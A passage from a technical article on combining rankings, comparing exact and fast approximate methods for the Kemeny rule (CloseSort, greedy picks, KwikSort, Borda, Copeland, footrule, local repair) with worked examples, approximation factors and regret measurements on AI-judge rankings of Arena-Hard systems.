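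The 2026 revision of the paper also gives timings for rankings from PrefLib, a public collection of preference data. The timings were measured on a MacBook Air, with the commercial solver Gurobi doing the final search. The table compares settling pairs first with using only the majority blocks. It groups the lists by φ, the noise parameter of the Mallows model. When φ is near 1, the judges' rankings are almost random.

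| Items | Estimated φ | Pairs settled first | Average time, pairs settled first | Average time, blocks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81–120 | 0.8–0.9 | 96.8% | 0.11 s | 5.3 s |
| 81–120 | 0.9–1.0 | 76.0% | 0.94 s | 10.1 s |
| 161–700 | 0.8–0.9 | 98.7% | 0.52 s | 26.9 s |
| 321–1,080 | 0.9–1.0 | 96.4% | 3.5 s | not tested |

The last row covers lists whose largest majority block has more than 200 items, which the comparison method was too slow to handle. Four PrefLib lists still took more than the five minutes allowed, as did four simulated lists of 100 items with five almost random judges. An exact method can therefore usually rank a leaderboard of 100 systems, and some leaderboards of several hundred, but this isn't guaranteed for a particular panel. Romano and colleagues also say that exact methods need a lot of computation for a few hundred items, especially when the judges disagree.

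*Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) adds a greedy version that decides the order of more pairs, but some of its choices may be wrong, so the resulting ranking may no longer be optimal.

### CloseSort

*Close and Sort* describes a much faster exact method, CloseSort, for tables with a special structure. It starts from the log-odds that one item should rank above another, as in the weighted version of the Kemeny rule. Put these in a table and call the entry for items i and j W(i, j). The table has *rank two* if we can give each item an arrow in the plane, with coordinates (x, y), so that

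W(i, j) = x_i × y_j − y_i × x_j

for every pair. The entry is positive when the shorter turn from i's arrow to j's is anticlockwise. Three arrows of equal length, pointing 120 degrees apart, therefore give a cycle. If every y is 1, the formula becomes x_i − x_j. Each item then has a single score, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and there are no cycles.

Every table for three items has this structure, but most tables for four don't. Four items have it only if

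W(A, B) × W(C, D) − W(A, C) × W(B, D) + W(A, D) × W(B, C) = 0.

The same method works with margins instead of log-odds, which gives the ordinary Kemeny rule. But in the five-judge example, the margins give 1 × 5 − 1 × 5 + 1 × 5 = 5, so CloseSort has no guarantee there.

When the structure does hold, finding the best ranking becomes a problem about areas. Draw the items' arrows end to end in the order of the ranking, then add a closing arrow back to the start. The log-odds of all the pairs, taken in ranking order, add up to exactly twice the area of this polygon, where any part traced clockwise counts as negative. The best ranking is therefore the one with the largest area. With a fixed set of edges, the area is largest when the polygon has no dents, and this happens when the edges are in order of direction. The method has three steps:

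1. Add up all the items' arrows and reverse the result to get the closing arrow.
2. Sort all the arrows anticlockwise by direction.
3. Start just after the closing arrow and read off the items.

The earlier example of log-odds for four items comes from these arrows, if we multiply its log-odds by ten:

| Arrow | Coordinates | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Closing arrow | (−2, 2) | 135° |
| C | (−3, −4) | 233° |
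| A | (4, −3) | 323° |
| B | (1, 3) | 72° |
| D | (0, 2) | 90° |

Going anticlockwise from the closing arrow gives C, A, B, D, the same ranking as before. The polygon has an area of 19.5, and the log-odds add up to 39.

The polygon also shows how close the second-best ranking is to the best. Applying the formula for W to each arrow and the next one round the circle, including the closing arrow, gives a set of values. The smallest, δ, is the difference in log-likelihood between the two rankings. In the example the values are 14, 25, 15, 2 and 4, so δ is 2. The 2 comes from B and D, and swapping them gives the second-best ranking.

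Real tables rarely have rank two exactly. We can still find a rank-two table close to the real one, run CloseSort on it and add up the absolute differences between the two tables, counting each pair once. The resulting ranking's log-likelihood on the real table is within this total of the best possible. If the total is less than δ, the ranking must also be optimal for the real table. No larger limit would guarantee this, because changing one entry by just over δ can make another ranking better.

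This certificate will often fail on long lists, since the total covers every pair and δ is only the smallest of n + 1 values. A failed certificate doesn't mean the ranking is wrong. When *Close and Sort* added random differences to rank-two tables with 8, 12 or 16 items, the ranking stayed optimal in every test where the total was at most four times δ. At 64 times δ, it was still optimal in 36 percent of the tests with 8 items and in every test with 16.

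CloseSort took 52 microseconds for 18 items, about 8,400 times less than dynamic programming, although that time doesn't include finding the arrows. For eight items it saves a fraction of a millisecond, so it is more useful for long lists, or as an approximation when the judges' preferences contain cycles. It needs a comparison for every pair. If some comparisons are missing, the log-odds no longer add up to the area of the polygon and the exact method doesn't apply.

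## Replacing the exact search with a greedy or other fast method

Exact search usually works for lists of up to about a hundred items. For longer lists, or when the judges disagree so much that the search doesn't finish, people use a fast method that returns a good ranking, though it isn't guaranteed to be the best. Many programs also use a fast method on short lists because it takes only a few lines of code.

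Two numbers describe how far a fast method's ranking can fall short of the best one. The *score gap* is the percentage by which the ranking's Kemeny cost exceeds the lowest possible cost. A ranking with 7 disagreements where 6 are possible has a score gap of 17 percent. An *approximation factor* is a proven limit that holds for every panel. A method with a factor of 2 never returns a ranking with more than twice the lowest possible number of disagreements. The factor describes only the worst case, so typical score gaps have to be measured in experiments.

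### Taking the largest total margin first

A *greedy method* builds a ranking by making the best-looking choice at each step and never revises it. Cohen, Schapire and Singer, in *Learning to Order Things* (1999), describe a simple one:

1. Add up each item's margins over all the other items.
2. Put the item with the highest total in the next free place from the top.
3. Remove that item and recalculate the totals for the rest.
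4. Repeat until no items remain.

The greedy method's first pick is always the Borda winner, because total margins and Borda scores rank the items in the same order. Its later picks can differ from the Borda order, because it ignores the items it has already placed.

In the five-judge example, three judges rank A, B, C, D and two rank B, C, D, A. The totals develop like this:

| Step | A | B | C | D | Pick |
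|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | −1 | −11 | B |
| 2 | 2 | – | 4 | −6 | C |
| 3 | 1 | – | – | −1 | A |
| 4 | – | – | – | 0 | D |

The result is B, C, A, D, with a Kemeny cost of 8, compared with 7 for the Borda order B, A, C, D and 6 for the Kemeny ranking A, B, C, D. Recalculating the totals therefore made the result worse. Once B was removed, C's heavy defeat by B no longer counted, so C overtook A even though A beats C.

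If we instead work from the bottom, placing the item with the lowest total last and repeating with the remaining items, we place D, then C, then B, and get the Kemeny ranking. The Baldwin rule eliminates items in this order. But if every judge's ranking were reversed, working from the top would give the Kemeny ranking instead, so neither direction is safer in general. Running both takes almost no extra time, and we can then keep the ranking that disagrees less with the judges.

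The loss can be much larger on a longer list. Suppose two judges rank A, B1, B2, …, B10 and a third ranks B1, B2, …, B10, A. The Kemeny ranking puts A first and disagrees only with the third judge, for a total of 10 pairwise disagreements. The Borda scores are 28 for B1, 25 for B2, 22 for B3, 20 for A and 19 for B4, so the Borda ranking puts A fourth. It disagrees with two judges instead of one on each of the three pairs where a B ranks above A, which raises the total to 13.

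The greedy method ranks A even lower. When r of the Bs remain, A's total margin is r and the first remaining B's is 3(r − 1) − 1. That B has the higher total, so it is placed next, until only two Bs are left and both totals are 2. If A wins that tie, eight Bs stand above it and the ranking has 8 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 18 pairwise disagreements with the judges.

| Number of Bs | Kemeny cost | Borda | Largest margin first |
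|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 13 | 18 |
| 100 | 100 | 133 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,333 | 1,998 |

As the list grows, the Borda count's cost approaches 4/3 of the lowest possible and the greedy method's cost approaches twice the lowest possible.

The greedy method can do worse with more judges. Suppose m − 1 judges put A first and one puts A last. The method picks Bs until only m − 1 of them remain, and its cost approaches m − 1 times the lowest possible cost as the number of Bs grows. With nine judges and 100 Bs, it puts 92 Bs above A, and its ranking costs 744, when 100 is possible. The method's cost therefore can't be bounded by a fixed multiple of the lowest cost for panels of every size.

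Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee about agreements with the judges, not disagreements. Their method always gets at least half as many agreements as the best ranking does. In the eleven-item example, the three judges give 165 verdicts, of which the best ranking agrees with 155 and the greedy one with 147. The greedy ranking therefore has 95 percent as many agreements as the best ranking, but 80 percent more disagreements (18 instead of 10).

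Ailon and Mohri (2007), in *An Efficient Reduction of Ranking to Classification*, restate the guarantee in terms of disagreements. The share of verdicts that the greedy ranking disagrees with is at most one half plus half the share that the optimal ranking disagrees with. This guarantee is weak because either any given ranking or its reverse agrees with at least half the verdicts.

### Placing undefeated items first and winless items last

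Peter Eades, Xuemin Lin and W. F. Smyth published another greedy method in 1993. It uses only the majority graph, so it ignores the size of the margins. Liu and colleagues use it to turn an AI judge's comparisons into rewards for training. The method repeats these steps:

1. If an item loses to no remaining item, put it in the next free place from the top.
2. If an item beats no remaining item, put it in the next free place from the bottom.
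3. If there is no such item, take the one with the most wins minus losses and put it in the next free place from the top.

In the five-judge example, A loses to no other item, so the method puts it first, followed by B, C and D. This is the Kemeny ranking, with a Kemeny score of 6. The method also finds the Kemeny ranking in the eleven-item example, and it always does so when the number of judges is odd and the majority preferences contain no cycles. Knowing that a method is greedy therefore tells us very little about how much worse its ranking will score than the Kemeny ranking.

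The method can go wrong when the verdicts form a cycle. Suppose one judge compares eight answers in pairs. It puts B1 to B7 in the right order and prefers the best answer, A, to B1 through B5, but wrongly prefers B6 and B7 to A. The ranking A, B1, …, B7 contradicts only those two verdicts. But every answer has at least one win and one loss, so the method goes to step 3. A has five wins and two losses, while B1 has six wins and one loss, so B1 goes first. B2, B3 and B4 follow for the same reason, as does B5 if it wins a tie with B6. A then ends up last, which contradicts five verdicts. With 100 answers, the same pattern would contradict 97 verdicts instead of two.

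This can matter in training, because Liu and colleagues discard the verdicts that contradict the ranking and then reward each answer by its remaining wins minus losses. In the eight-answer example, this would lower A's reward from 3 to −2, whereas discarding the two wrong verdicts would raise it to 5. The method takes under a millisecond for up to eight answers, but so does exact dynamic programming.

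The 1993 guarantee allows such cases. It limits the number of contradicted arrows to half the number of arrows minus a sixth of the number of items, so the limit for eight answers is 12.

Complete rankings do prevent them, at least with an odd number of judges. Suppose the method picks v although some remaining items beat it. We can compare the cost of overruling those majorities with the smaller counts, which every ranking has to pay:

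- If at least a quarter of the judges prefer v to an item that beats it, overruling the others costs at most three times the smaller count for that pair.
- Let d be the number of remaining items that more than three quarters of the judges prefer to v. At least one of these, u, beats half or more of the other d − 1, and it also beats v. But u can't have more wins than v, so at least (d + 1)/2 of the items that v beats must beat u. Let w be one of them. More than half the judges put w above u, and fewer than a quarter put v above u, so more than a quarter put w above v. The smaller counts for these pairs of v and w therefore add up to more than dm/8. Overruling the d majorities costs at most dm, which is less than eight times as much.

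The pairs of v and w also add their smaller counts to the total once. Each pick therefore adds at most nine times the sum of the smaller counts of the pairs it settles, so the whole ranking's total is at most nine times the lowest possible. The true limit is probably well below nine.

### Locking in the strongest majorities

*Ranked pairs* uses the size of the margins but not their totals:

1. List all pairs from the largest margin to the smallest.
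2. Go down the list and lock in each majority, unless it would form a cycle with the majorities already locked in.
3. Read the ranking off the locked majorities.

Without cycles nothing gets skipped, so an odd panel always gets the Kemeny ranking. With cycles, one strong majority can force the method to skip many weaker ones. Here are ten judges and twelve items:

| Judges | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A1, …, A10, B, C |
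| 3 | B, C, A1, …, A10 |
| 3 | C, A1, …, A10, B |

Suppose each of A1, …, A10 beats B by 7 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 3, and C beats each A by 6 to 4. Ranked pairs locks in the 7–3 majorities first, then has to skip all ten majorities for C over an A. Its ranking is A1, …, A10, B, C, which has 93 pairwise disagreements with the judges. Overruling only the majority for B over C gives C, A1, …, A10, B, which has 77.

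Longer cycles can make the loss larger. Arrange nine groups of items in a circle, G1 to G9. Two judges rank the groups in order from G1 to G9. Eight more follow the same circular order but start at G2, G3 and so on up to G9, with one judge for each starting point. Each group then beats the next by 9 to 1, except that G9 beats G1 by 8 to 2. Ranked pairs locks in all the 9–1 majorities and puts G1 at the top and G9 at the bottom, although eight of the ten judges rank G9 above G1. If G1 and G9 each contain many items and the other groups contain one item each, nearly all the disagreements are between G1 and G9, and the ranking's total disagreement with the judges approaches four times the minimum. Adding more groups and judges raises this ratio without limit.

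Cohen and colleagues also warn against adding the strongest preferences first. They report that, for tables in which some comparisons may be missing, the best order can have more agreements than the order this method produces, by a factor that grows with the number of items.

### KwikSort

Nir Ailon, Moses Charikar and Alantha Newman adapted the sorting method Quicksort to this problem and called the result *KwikSort*. Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra, in *Ordering by weighted number of wins gives a good ranking*, describe its steps:

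1. Pick one item at random as the *pivot*.
2. Put every item that beats the pivot above it and every other item below it.
3. Sort the two groups separately in the same way.

In the five-judge example, every choice of pivot gives the same ranking. With C as the pivot, A and B go above it and D goes below, and sorting the upper group puts A before B. Cycles cause errors because the method never compares items on opposite sides of a pivot. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, choosing A as the pivot gives C, A, B, even though a majority prefers B to C.

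*Improved Differentially Private Algorithms for Rank Aggregation* (Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for complete rankings, KwikSort's total disagreement with the judges is on average at most twice the minimum possible. The average is over the algorithm's random choices, so a single run can do worse. Running it twenty times and keeping the ranking with the least disagreement is an easy precaution.

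Like other sorting methods, KwikSort can also reduce the number of pairs the judges have to compare. If the verdicts are consistent, it needs about 650 pairs on average for 100 items, instead of 4,950. Ailon and Mohri show that finding only the top k of n items takes even fewer, roughly k log k + n.

If each item is simply good or bad, sorting by random pivots adds, on average, no errors beyond those in the comparisons. No method without randomness can guarantee fewer than twice as many errors as the comparisons contain. But sorting by pivots skips some comparisons, which then can't be used to check the result, so comparing every pair is still better for a short list.

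### Choosing one judge's ranking

We could also calculate the Kemeny cost of each judge's ranking and return the ranking with the lowest cost. This method has a good approximation guarantee with a short proof, though it seems odd to assemble a panel and then publish one judge's ranking.

Let K be the lowest possible cost and r a Kemeny ranking. The distances from r to the m judges add up to K, so the closest judge is at a distance x of at most K/m. Going from this judge's ranking to another judge's ranking by way of r can't be shorter than going directly. The distance between the two judges is therefore at most x plus the other judge's distance from r. Adding this up over the other m − 1 judges gives

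cost of the closest judge's ranking ≤ (m − 1)x + (K − x) = K + (m − 2)x ≤ (2 − 2/m) × K.

Of the m judges' rankings, the one with the lowest total disagreement with the others has at most 2 − 2/m times the total disagreement of the Kemeny ranking. De, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, credit this factor to Therese Biedl and colleagues. It is 4/3 for three judges, 1.6 for five and about 1.78 for nine. Averaging over all judges shows that the ranking of a judge chosen at random also meets this limit on average.

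A panel can reach the limit exactly. Suppose five judges each rank ten items correctly except for one swap. One judge swaps the first and second items, another swaps the third and fourth, and so on. The correct order disagrees with each judge on one pair, for a total of 5 disagreements. Any two judges disagree on two pairs, so every judge's ranking has a total of 4 × 2 = 8 disagreements, or 1.6 times as many. The Borda count gets the order right here. People use a panel so that small independent mistakes cancel, but choosing one judge's ranking keeps that judge's mistakes.

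### Spearman's footrule

*Spearman's footrule* measures the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each item moves. For the rankings A, B, C, D and B, C, D, A, it is 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, while the Kendall distance is 3. Persi Diaconis and Ronald Graham proved in 1977 that the footrule is at least the Kendall distance and at most twice it.

Finding the ranking with the lowest total footrule distance is much easier than finding a Kemeny ranking, because the cost of putting an item in a given place doesn't depend on where the other items go. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rank aggregation methods for the Web*, calculate the cost of every item in every place, then match items to places at the lowest total cost. Standard software solves this matching problem in polynomial time. The costs for the five-judge example are:

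| Item | 1st place | 2nd place | 3rd place | 4th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 7 | 12 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 13 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The first entry is 6 because two judges put A three places below first. The matching with the smallest total is A, B, C, D, at 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12, so the footrule also gives the Kemeny ranking.

The factor of 2 follows directly. The footrule ranking's Kemeny cost is at most its total footrule distance. That distance is at most the Kemeny ranking's total footrule distance, which is at most twice the Kemeny ranking's cost.

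Phung and Hamel give a much shorter running time for the footrule ranking, proportional to n log n. This is consistent with sorting the items by their median rank. Dwork and colleagues show that this sort is optimal when the medians are exactly the places 1 to n. The five-judge example meets this condition, but when two items share a median we still need the matching. The matching requires complete rankings. If judges leave out different items, minimising the footrule also becomes NP-hard, so Dwork and colleagues use a version that divides each rank by the length of the list.

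### Sorting by wins or by Borda score

The Copeland rule, which sorts items by majority wins minus losses, finds the Kemeny ranking whenever the number of judges is odd and their majority preferences contain no cycles, since each item then has a different number of wins. Cycles usually produce ties, which the rule doesn't break. Phung and Hamel give it an approximation factor of 4 for complete rankings, however the ties are broken, and 9 for tables of pairwise comparisons that may not come from rankings.

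The Borda count can also be used to approximate the Kemeny rule. Colombo and colleagues use it this way, and cite a comparison in which it was about ten times faster than other approximate methods. The factor of 5 they rely on comes from Coppersmith and colleagues. The proof uses the distance between each item's place in a ranking and its average rank across the judges. The sum of these distances is the ranking's *displacement*, and all Kemeny costs here are divided by the number of judges.

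1. Any ranking's displacement is at most twice its cost per judge. An item can only be k places away from its rank with a judge if they disagree on at least k pairs that include it, and each pair includes two items.
2. The Borda order has the smallest displacement of all rankings, because it sorts the items by average rank.
3. The costs per judge of two rankings differ by at most the footrule distance between them, and this is at most the sum of their displacements.

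Let c be the lowest cost per judge. The Kemeny ranking's displacement is at most 2c by step 1, and the Borda order's is at most 2c by step 2. Their costs therefore differ by at most 4c, so the Borda order's cost is at most 5c. In the five-judge example, c is 6/5 = 1.2, and the Kemeny ranking's displacement is 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.4, which equals the limit in step 1. The Borda order's cost is 1.4 per judge, far below the theorem's limit of 6.

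Coppersmith and colleagues also construct tables of comparisons, full of cycles, for which the ratio gets as close to 5 as we like. But no panel of complete rankings can produce these tables, so they left open how high the ratio can go for real panels. In the example with A and a long list of Bs, if one of m judges puts A last, the Borda ranking's total disagreement with the judges approaches 2 − 2/m times the minimum. This multiple approaches 2 as the number of judges grows, so the worst-case ratio for complete rankings is at least 2.

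### The proven factors

In the table, "none" means the ratio can grow without limit. The last column covers any table in which the two counts for each pair add up to the number of judges, including a table of one judge's comparisons that contain cycles.

| Method | Factor for complete rankings | Factor for any such table |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation scheme | Any factor above 1 | Any factor above 1 |
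| Rounding a linear program | 4/3 | 2.5 on average |
| KwikSort or a judge's ranking, whichever is cheaper | 11/7 on average | – |
| Improved KwikSort without random choices | 8/5 | – |
| KwikSort | 2 on average | 3 with one verdict per pair, otherwise 5 |
| Cheapest judge's ranking | 2 − 2/m | – |
| Spearman's footrule | 2 | – |
| Copeland | 4 | 9 |
| Borda | 5 | 5 |
| Eades, Lin and Smyth | 9 with an odd panel | None |
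| Largest total margin first | None | None |
| Ranked pairs | None | None |

*Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) lists the factors 4/3, 11/7 and 8/5. The linear program lets the integer program's variables take any value between 0 and 1, and rounding turns its solution back into a ranking. Coppersmith and colleagues give the figure of 2.5 and the KwikSort factors in the last column.

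Claire Kenyon-Mathieu and Warren Schudy published an *approximation scheme* in 2007 that lets the user choose the factor. A factor of 1.01, for example, guarantees a ranking whose total disagreement with the judges' rankings is within one percent of the lowest possible. The scheme's running time is polynomial for any fixed factor but grows extremely fast as the factor approaches 1, and De and colleagues describe the scheme as not very practical.

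Choosing the judge's ranking with the least total disagreement is simple, but it has a good guarantee for small panels. With three judges, its approximation factor matches the linear program's 4/3, and with four, its factor of 1.5 is below 11/7. But a method with a better factor doesn't always return a better ranking. In the example with five small mistakes, this method has a factor of 1.6 and returned a ranking with a total disagreement of 8, while the Borda count, with a factor of 5, found the optimum.

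### Repairing a ranking

Whatever method produced a ranking, we can often improve it cheaply. If a majority prefers an item to the one directly above it, swapping the two reduces the cost by the margin. Dwork and colleagues call their version of this repair *local Kemenization*:

1. Start a new list with the top item of the old ranking.
2. Add the next item from the old ranking at the bottom.
3. Move it up as long as a majority prefers it to the item directly above.
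4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the remaining items.

After the repair, no majority prefers an item to the one directly above it. The repair reverses the order of two items only if a majority prefers the opposite order, and it puts a Condorcet winner first if there is one. Dwork and colleagues designed it for combining search results, where it moves down spam pages that have gained high ranks in fewer than half of the search engines.

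In the five-judge example, the greedy ranking was B, C, A, D. The repair keeps B above C, moves A above both, and adds D at the bottom, giving the Kemeny ranking A, B, C, D. In the eleven-item example, it also moves A to the top, which removes the whole loss. With an odd number of judges and no majority cycles, the repair produces the Kemeny ranking from any starting order, even an alphabetical one. There is therefore little reason to publish an unrepaired greedy ranking if the aim is a low Kemeny score.

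Swapping neighbours can miss an error when the majority preferences form a cycle. In the ten-judge example, ranked pairs returned A1, …, A10, B, C. Every item beats the one directly below it, so no swap of neighbours reduces the number of disagreements. But moving C to the top does. It goes against the majority that prefers B to C, which has a margin of 4, and agrees with the majorities that prefer C to each of the ten As, which have a margin of 2 each. This saves 20 − 4 = 16 disagreements and gives the Kemeny ranking. A better repair tries each item in every position and adds up the margins between that item and those it passes to find how many disagreements each move would save.

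A more thorough repair takes a short segment of the ranking, say eight neighbouring items, and finds its best order exactly by dynamic programming. Pairs with items outside the segment keep their order, so the total number of disagreements with the judges can't rise. We then move the segment along by a few places and repeat until no segment improves. In the ten-judge example, segments of three items are too short to fix the error, because moving C above one A removes fewer disagreements than moving it above B adds. Segments of five contain three As, so moving C up removes 6 disagreements and adds 4. Reordering later segments then moves C to the top.

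Cohen and colleagues split the items into groups linked by cycles, search every order within small groups (up to about five items), and use the greedy method only for larger groups. In the five-judge and eleven-item examples, every item is its own group, so this approach avoids all the greedy method's errors.

Karpinski and Schudy (2010), in *Faster Algorithms for Feedback Arc Set Tournament, Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, turn a repair into an exact method. They start from the Borda order and calculate how far each item could be from its place in a Kemeny ranking. If the Borda order costs C per judge, and b of those disagreements involve the item, the distance is at most

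4 × √(2C) + 2b.

Dynamic programming then searches only the rankings within these limits. In the eleven-item example, C is 13/3, so the first term alone is almost 12 places, which is longer than the list. The limits help only with much longer lists on which the judges largely agree.

### Limiting the loss without knowing the optimum

A proven factor has to cover every possible panel, but we can get a much better limit for the panel we actually have. The sum of the smaller counts, L, is a lower bound on the cost of any ranking. If our ranking costs K, then

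score gap ≤ K/L − 1.

The calculation needs only the pairwise table. In the five-judge example L is 6, so anyone who has the Borda ranking, with its cost of 7, knows that the score gap is at most 17 percent. (If L is 0, the judges agree on every pair and there is nothing to approximate.)

When there are cycles, the limit can be higher than the true gap. In the ten-judge example, the smaller counts are 3 for each A against B, 4 for each A against C, and 3 for B against C, so L is 30 + 40 + 3 = 73. The ranked-pairs result has a score of 93, which limits its score gap to 27 percent, while the true gap is 21 percent. Even the Kemeny ranking, with a score of 77, has a limit of 5 percent, although its true gap is zero. A low limit therefore proves that a ranking is good, but a good ranking can also have a high limit.

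We can raise L by using cycles of three items, because any ranking must overrule at least one majority in each cycle. We assign each cycle an amount and subtract it from the margins of its three pairs, never taking more from a pair in total than its margin. We then add the sum of these amounts to L. For the three judges who rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, L is 3 and all margins are 1. The one cycle adds 1, which gives 4, the cost of a Kemeny ranking.

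In the ten-judge example, A1, B and C form a cycle, and so do A2, B and C. C's margin over each A is 2, so each cycle can be assigned an amount of 2. Together these amounts use up B's margin of 4 over C, which both cycles share. The lower bound rises to 73 + 2 + 2 = 77, which proves that the ranking with C at the top is optimal.

Choosing these amounts by hand is impractical for a long list. The linear program chooses them automatically and gives a bound at least as high, but for hundreds of items it takes far longer than adding up the smaller counts. It makes sense to start with that sum, and to solve the linear program or search for a better ranking only if the limit on the score gap is too high for the purpose.

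## Measuring how much the fast methods lose

An approximation factor describes a fast method's error on the worst possible panel. To find out how much the method loses on more ordinary panels, researchers also compute the exact ranking and compare the method's ranking with it. They measure the difference in several ways, and the choice of measure can change which result looks worse.

### Four measures of loss

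The score gap is the percentage by which a ranking's Kemeny cost, its total number of pairwise disagreements with the judges, exceeds the lowest possible cost. In the five-judge example, three judges rank A, B, C, D and two rank B, C, D, A. The Borda order B, A, C, D has a cost of 7, and the best order, A, B, C, D, has a cost of 6, so the gap is 17 percent.

*Regret* uses margins instead. A ranking's score is the sum of the margins of the majorities it follows, minus the sum of the margins of those it overrules. Its regret is the best possible score minus its own score, divided by the sum of all the margins. In the example, the margins are 1, 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5, for a sum of 18. The Kemeny ranking follows every majority and scores 18. The Borda order overrules A's majority over B and scores 17 − 1 = 16, so its regret is 2/18, or 0.11.

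The third measure is the number of pairs that the fast ranking and the Kemeny ranking put in opposite order. The fourth is whether the two rankings put different items first.

| Method | Ranking | Kemeny cost | Score gap | Regret | Pairs reversed, out of 6 | First item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | A, B, C, D | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Borda | B, A, C, D | 7 | 17% | 0.11 | 1 | B |
| Largest total margin first | B, C, A, D | 8 | 33% | 0.22 | 2 | B |

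(If several Kemeny rankings tie, it is fairest to count reversed pairs from the nearest one, and to say that the winner has changed only if none of them puts the same item first.)

Each extra disagreement with a judge lowers a ranking's total by 2, so

regret = 2 × extra disagreements / sum of all margins,

score gap = extra disagreements / lowest possible cost.

When the judges agree about most pairs, the lowest possible number of disagreements is small and the margins are large, so the same number of extra disagreements gives a large score gap but a small regret. In the earlier example with eleven items, two judges rank A, B1, …, B10 and a third puts A last. The greedy method produces 18 disagreements when the minimum is 10, a score gap of 80 percent. The margins add up to 145, so the regret is 16/145, or 0.11. The greedy method therefore did worse here than in the four-item example when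 measured by score gap, but better when measured by regret.

### Why a small gap can change the winner

Swapping the top two items adds only the margin between them to the cost, and that margin can be as small as 1. The lowest possible cost tends to grow with the number of pairs, so on a long list, a ranking with the wrong winner can have a cost only a tiny percentage above the minimum.

In *Consensus ranking by quantum annealing*, Franch, Zardini and colleagues (2025) report that the best ranking they found for one simulated list of 50 items and 11 judges had 2,328 disagreements with the judges. Another ranking that often turned up had 2,329. They suspect that one pair of neighbouring items may have been the wrong way round. The gap is 0.04 percent, but if those two items were at the top of the list, the winner would be different. A gap of 1 percent on this list would mean 23 extra disagreements,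 enough to reverse many close pairs.

The two rankings can also have the same winner when the gap is large. Suppose all five judges in the example put a new item, E, first. The Kemeny cost is still 6 and the Borda order's cost is still 7, so the gap is still 17 percent, but both rankings now start with E.

If only the winner matters, we can measure how far a ranking can be from optimal before it might have a different winner. For each item, we put it first, order the others to minimize the total number of pairwise disagreements with the judges, and record that total. In the five-judge example, the totals are 6 for A, 7 for B, 12 for C and 17 for D, so any ranking with a total below 7 must have A first. The difference between the two lowest totals is a better guide to how secure the winner is than the score gap.

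### Seven similar systems on Arena-Hard

*Close and Sort* (November 2026) contains the most relevant measurements for AI judges. It uses public scores that ten AI judges gave to 63 systems on Arena-Hard. The researchers used 100 questions to sort the systems by strength, and divided the sorted list into nine groups of seven neighbours. They then split 200 other questions into 40 sets of five. Each combination of group, judge and set gives one *profile* with seven similar systems to rank, for a total of 3,600 profiles.

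Each profile combines one judge's rankings for five questions, so the questions take the place of the judges on a panel. This is a real test of combining five rankings of seven items, but five questions could produce more disagreement than five judges reading the same answers, because two systems may be good at different things. The systems are also old by now. The strongest group includes GPT-4o and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

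The researchers weighted each pair by log-odds instead of margins, after adding half a win to each side. A 3–2 pair has a weight of 0.34, a 4–1 pair 1.10 and a 5–0 pair 2.40. A unanimous pair therefore counts about seven times as much as a 3–2 pair, compared with five times as much under margins. With these weights, the Borda order's regret in the five-judge example falls from 0.11 to 0.08.

In 1,249 of the profiles (34.7 percent), at least three systems formed a majority cycle. For these profiles, *Close and Sort* reports the average regret of CloseSort and the Borda count, but only the average difference from CloseSort for the other methods. Adding that difference to CloseSort's average regret gives each method's average regret. For the Copeland rule, which sorts by majority wins minus losses, the result is 0.0553 + 0.0157 = 0.0710.

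| Method | Average regret with a cycle | Regret without a cycle, compared with CloseSort |
|---|---|---|
| CloseSort | 0.055 | – |
| Copeland | 0.071 | 0.010 lower |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.088 | 0.012 higher |
| Rank Centrality | 0.092 | 0.016 higher |
| Schulze | 0.097 | 0.017 lower |
| Borda | 0.099 | 0.020 higher |

*Rank Centrality* ranks items by how often a random walk that moves from losers to winners visits them. The *Schulze method* uses chains of majorities, such as A over B and B over C, where each chain is as strong as its weakest majority. It ranks A above C if the strongest chain from A to C is stronger than every chain from C to A.

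A regret of 0.099 means that the Borda order overruled, on average, an extra 4.9 percent of the total weight. CloseSort overruled an extra 2.8 percent. It wasn't exact here either, because it is exact only for a special kind of table and the researchers replaced each table with the nearest one of that kind. In most profiles with a cycle, this removed the cycle. In the 103 profiles where a cycle remained, CloseSort's advantage over the five other methods was much larger, between 0.084 and 0.151.

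In profiles without a cycle, the Schulze method and the Copeland rule both did better than CloseSort. Although the Copeland rule just counts wins, it also did slightly better than CloseSort over all 3,600 profiles, by 0.001.

The table doesn't give the regrets without a cycle, but we can work out minimum values. Regret is never negative, so if Schulze's was 0.017 lower than CloseSort's, CloseSort's was at least 0.017. The Copeland rule's was then at least 0.007 and the Borda count's at least 0.037. Some pairs must have been tied, because the Copeland rule always finds the best order when there are no cycles and no ties. Ties can happen even with five questions when a judge gives two answers the same score.

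Ties may also explain why the Schulze method did so badly with cycles. Five questions without ties allow only three strengths of majority (3–2, 4–1 and 5–0), so the strongest chains in each direction between two systems will often be equally strong. The method then cannot rank one system above the other.

The Borda count trailed the Copeland rule by about as much without cycles (0.030) as with them (0.028), so cycles aren't its main problem. As in the five-judge example, it lets large margins over weak items outweigh a narrow majority. The version tested here summed log-odds, which give lopsided pairs even more weight than the ordinary Borda count does, so the ordinary version might have lost somewhat less. Some people would say the Borda count hasn't lost anything, since it isn't designed to minimise disagreement. The regret matters only to someone who wanted the Kemeny ranking and used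 the Borda count as a shortcut.

With seven items there is no need for a shortcut anyway, because exact dynamic programming takes well under a millisecond.

### The cost of ignoring margins

The Copeland rule, KwikSort and the method of Eades, Lin and Smyth use only the winner of each pair, not the margin. An exact method can do the same by finding the ranking that overrules the fewest majorities, whatever their size.

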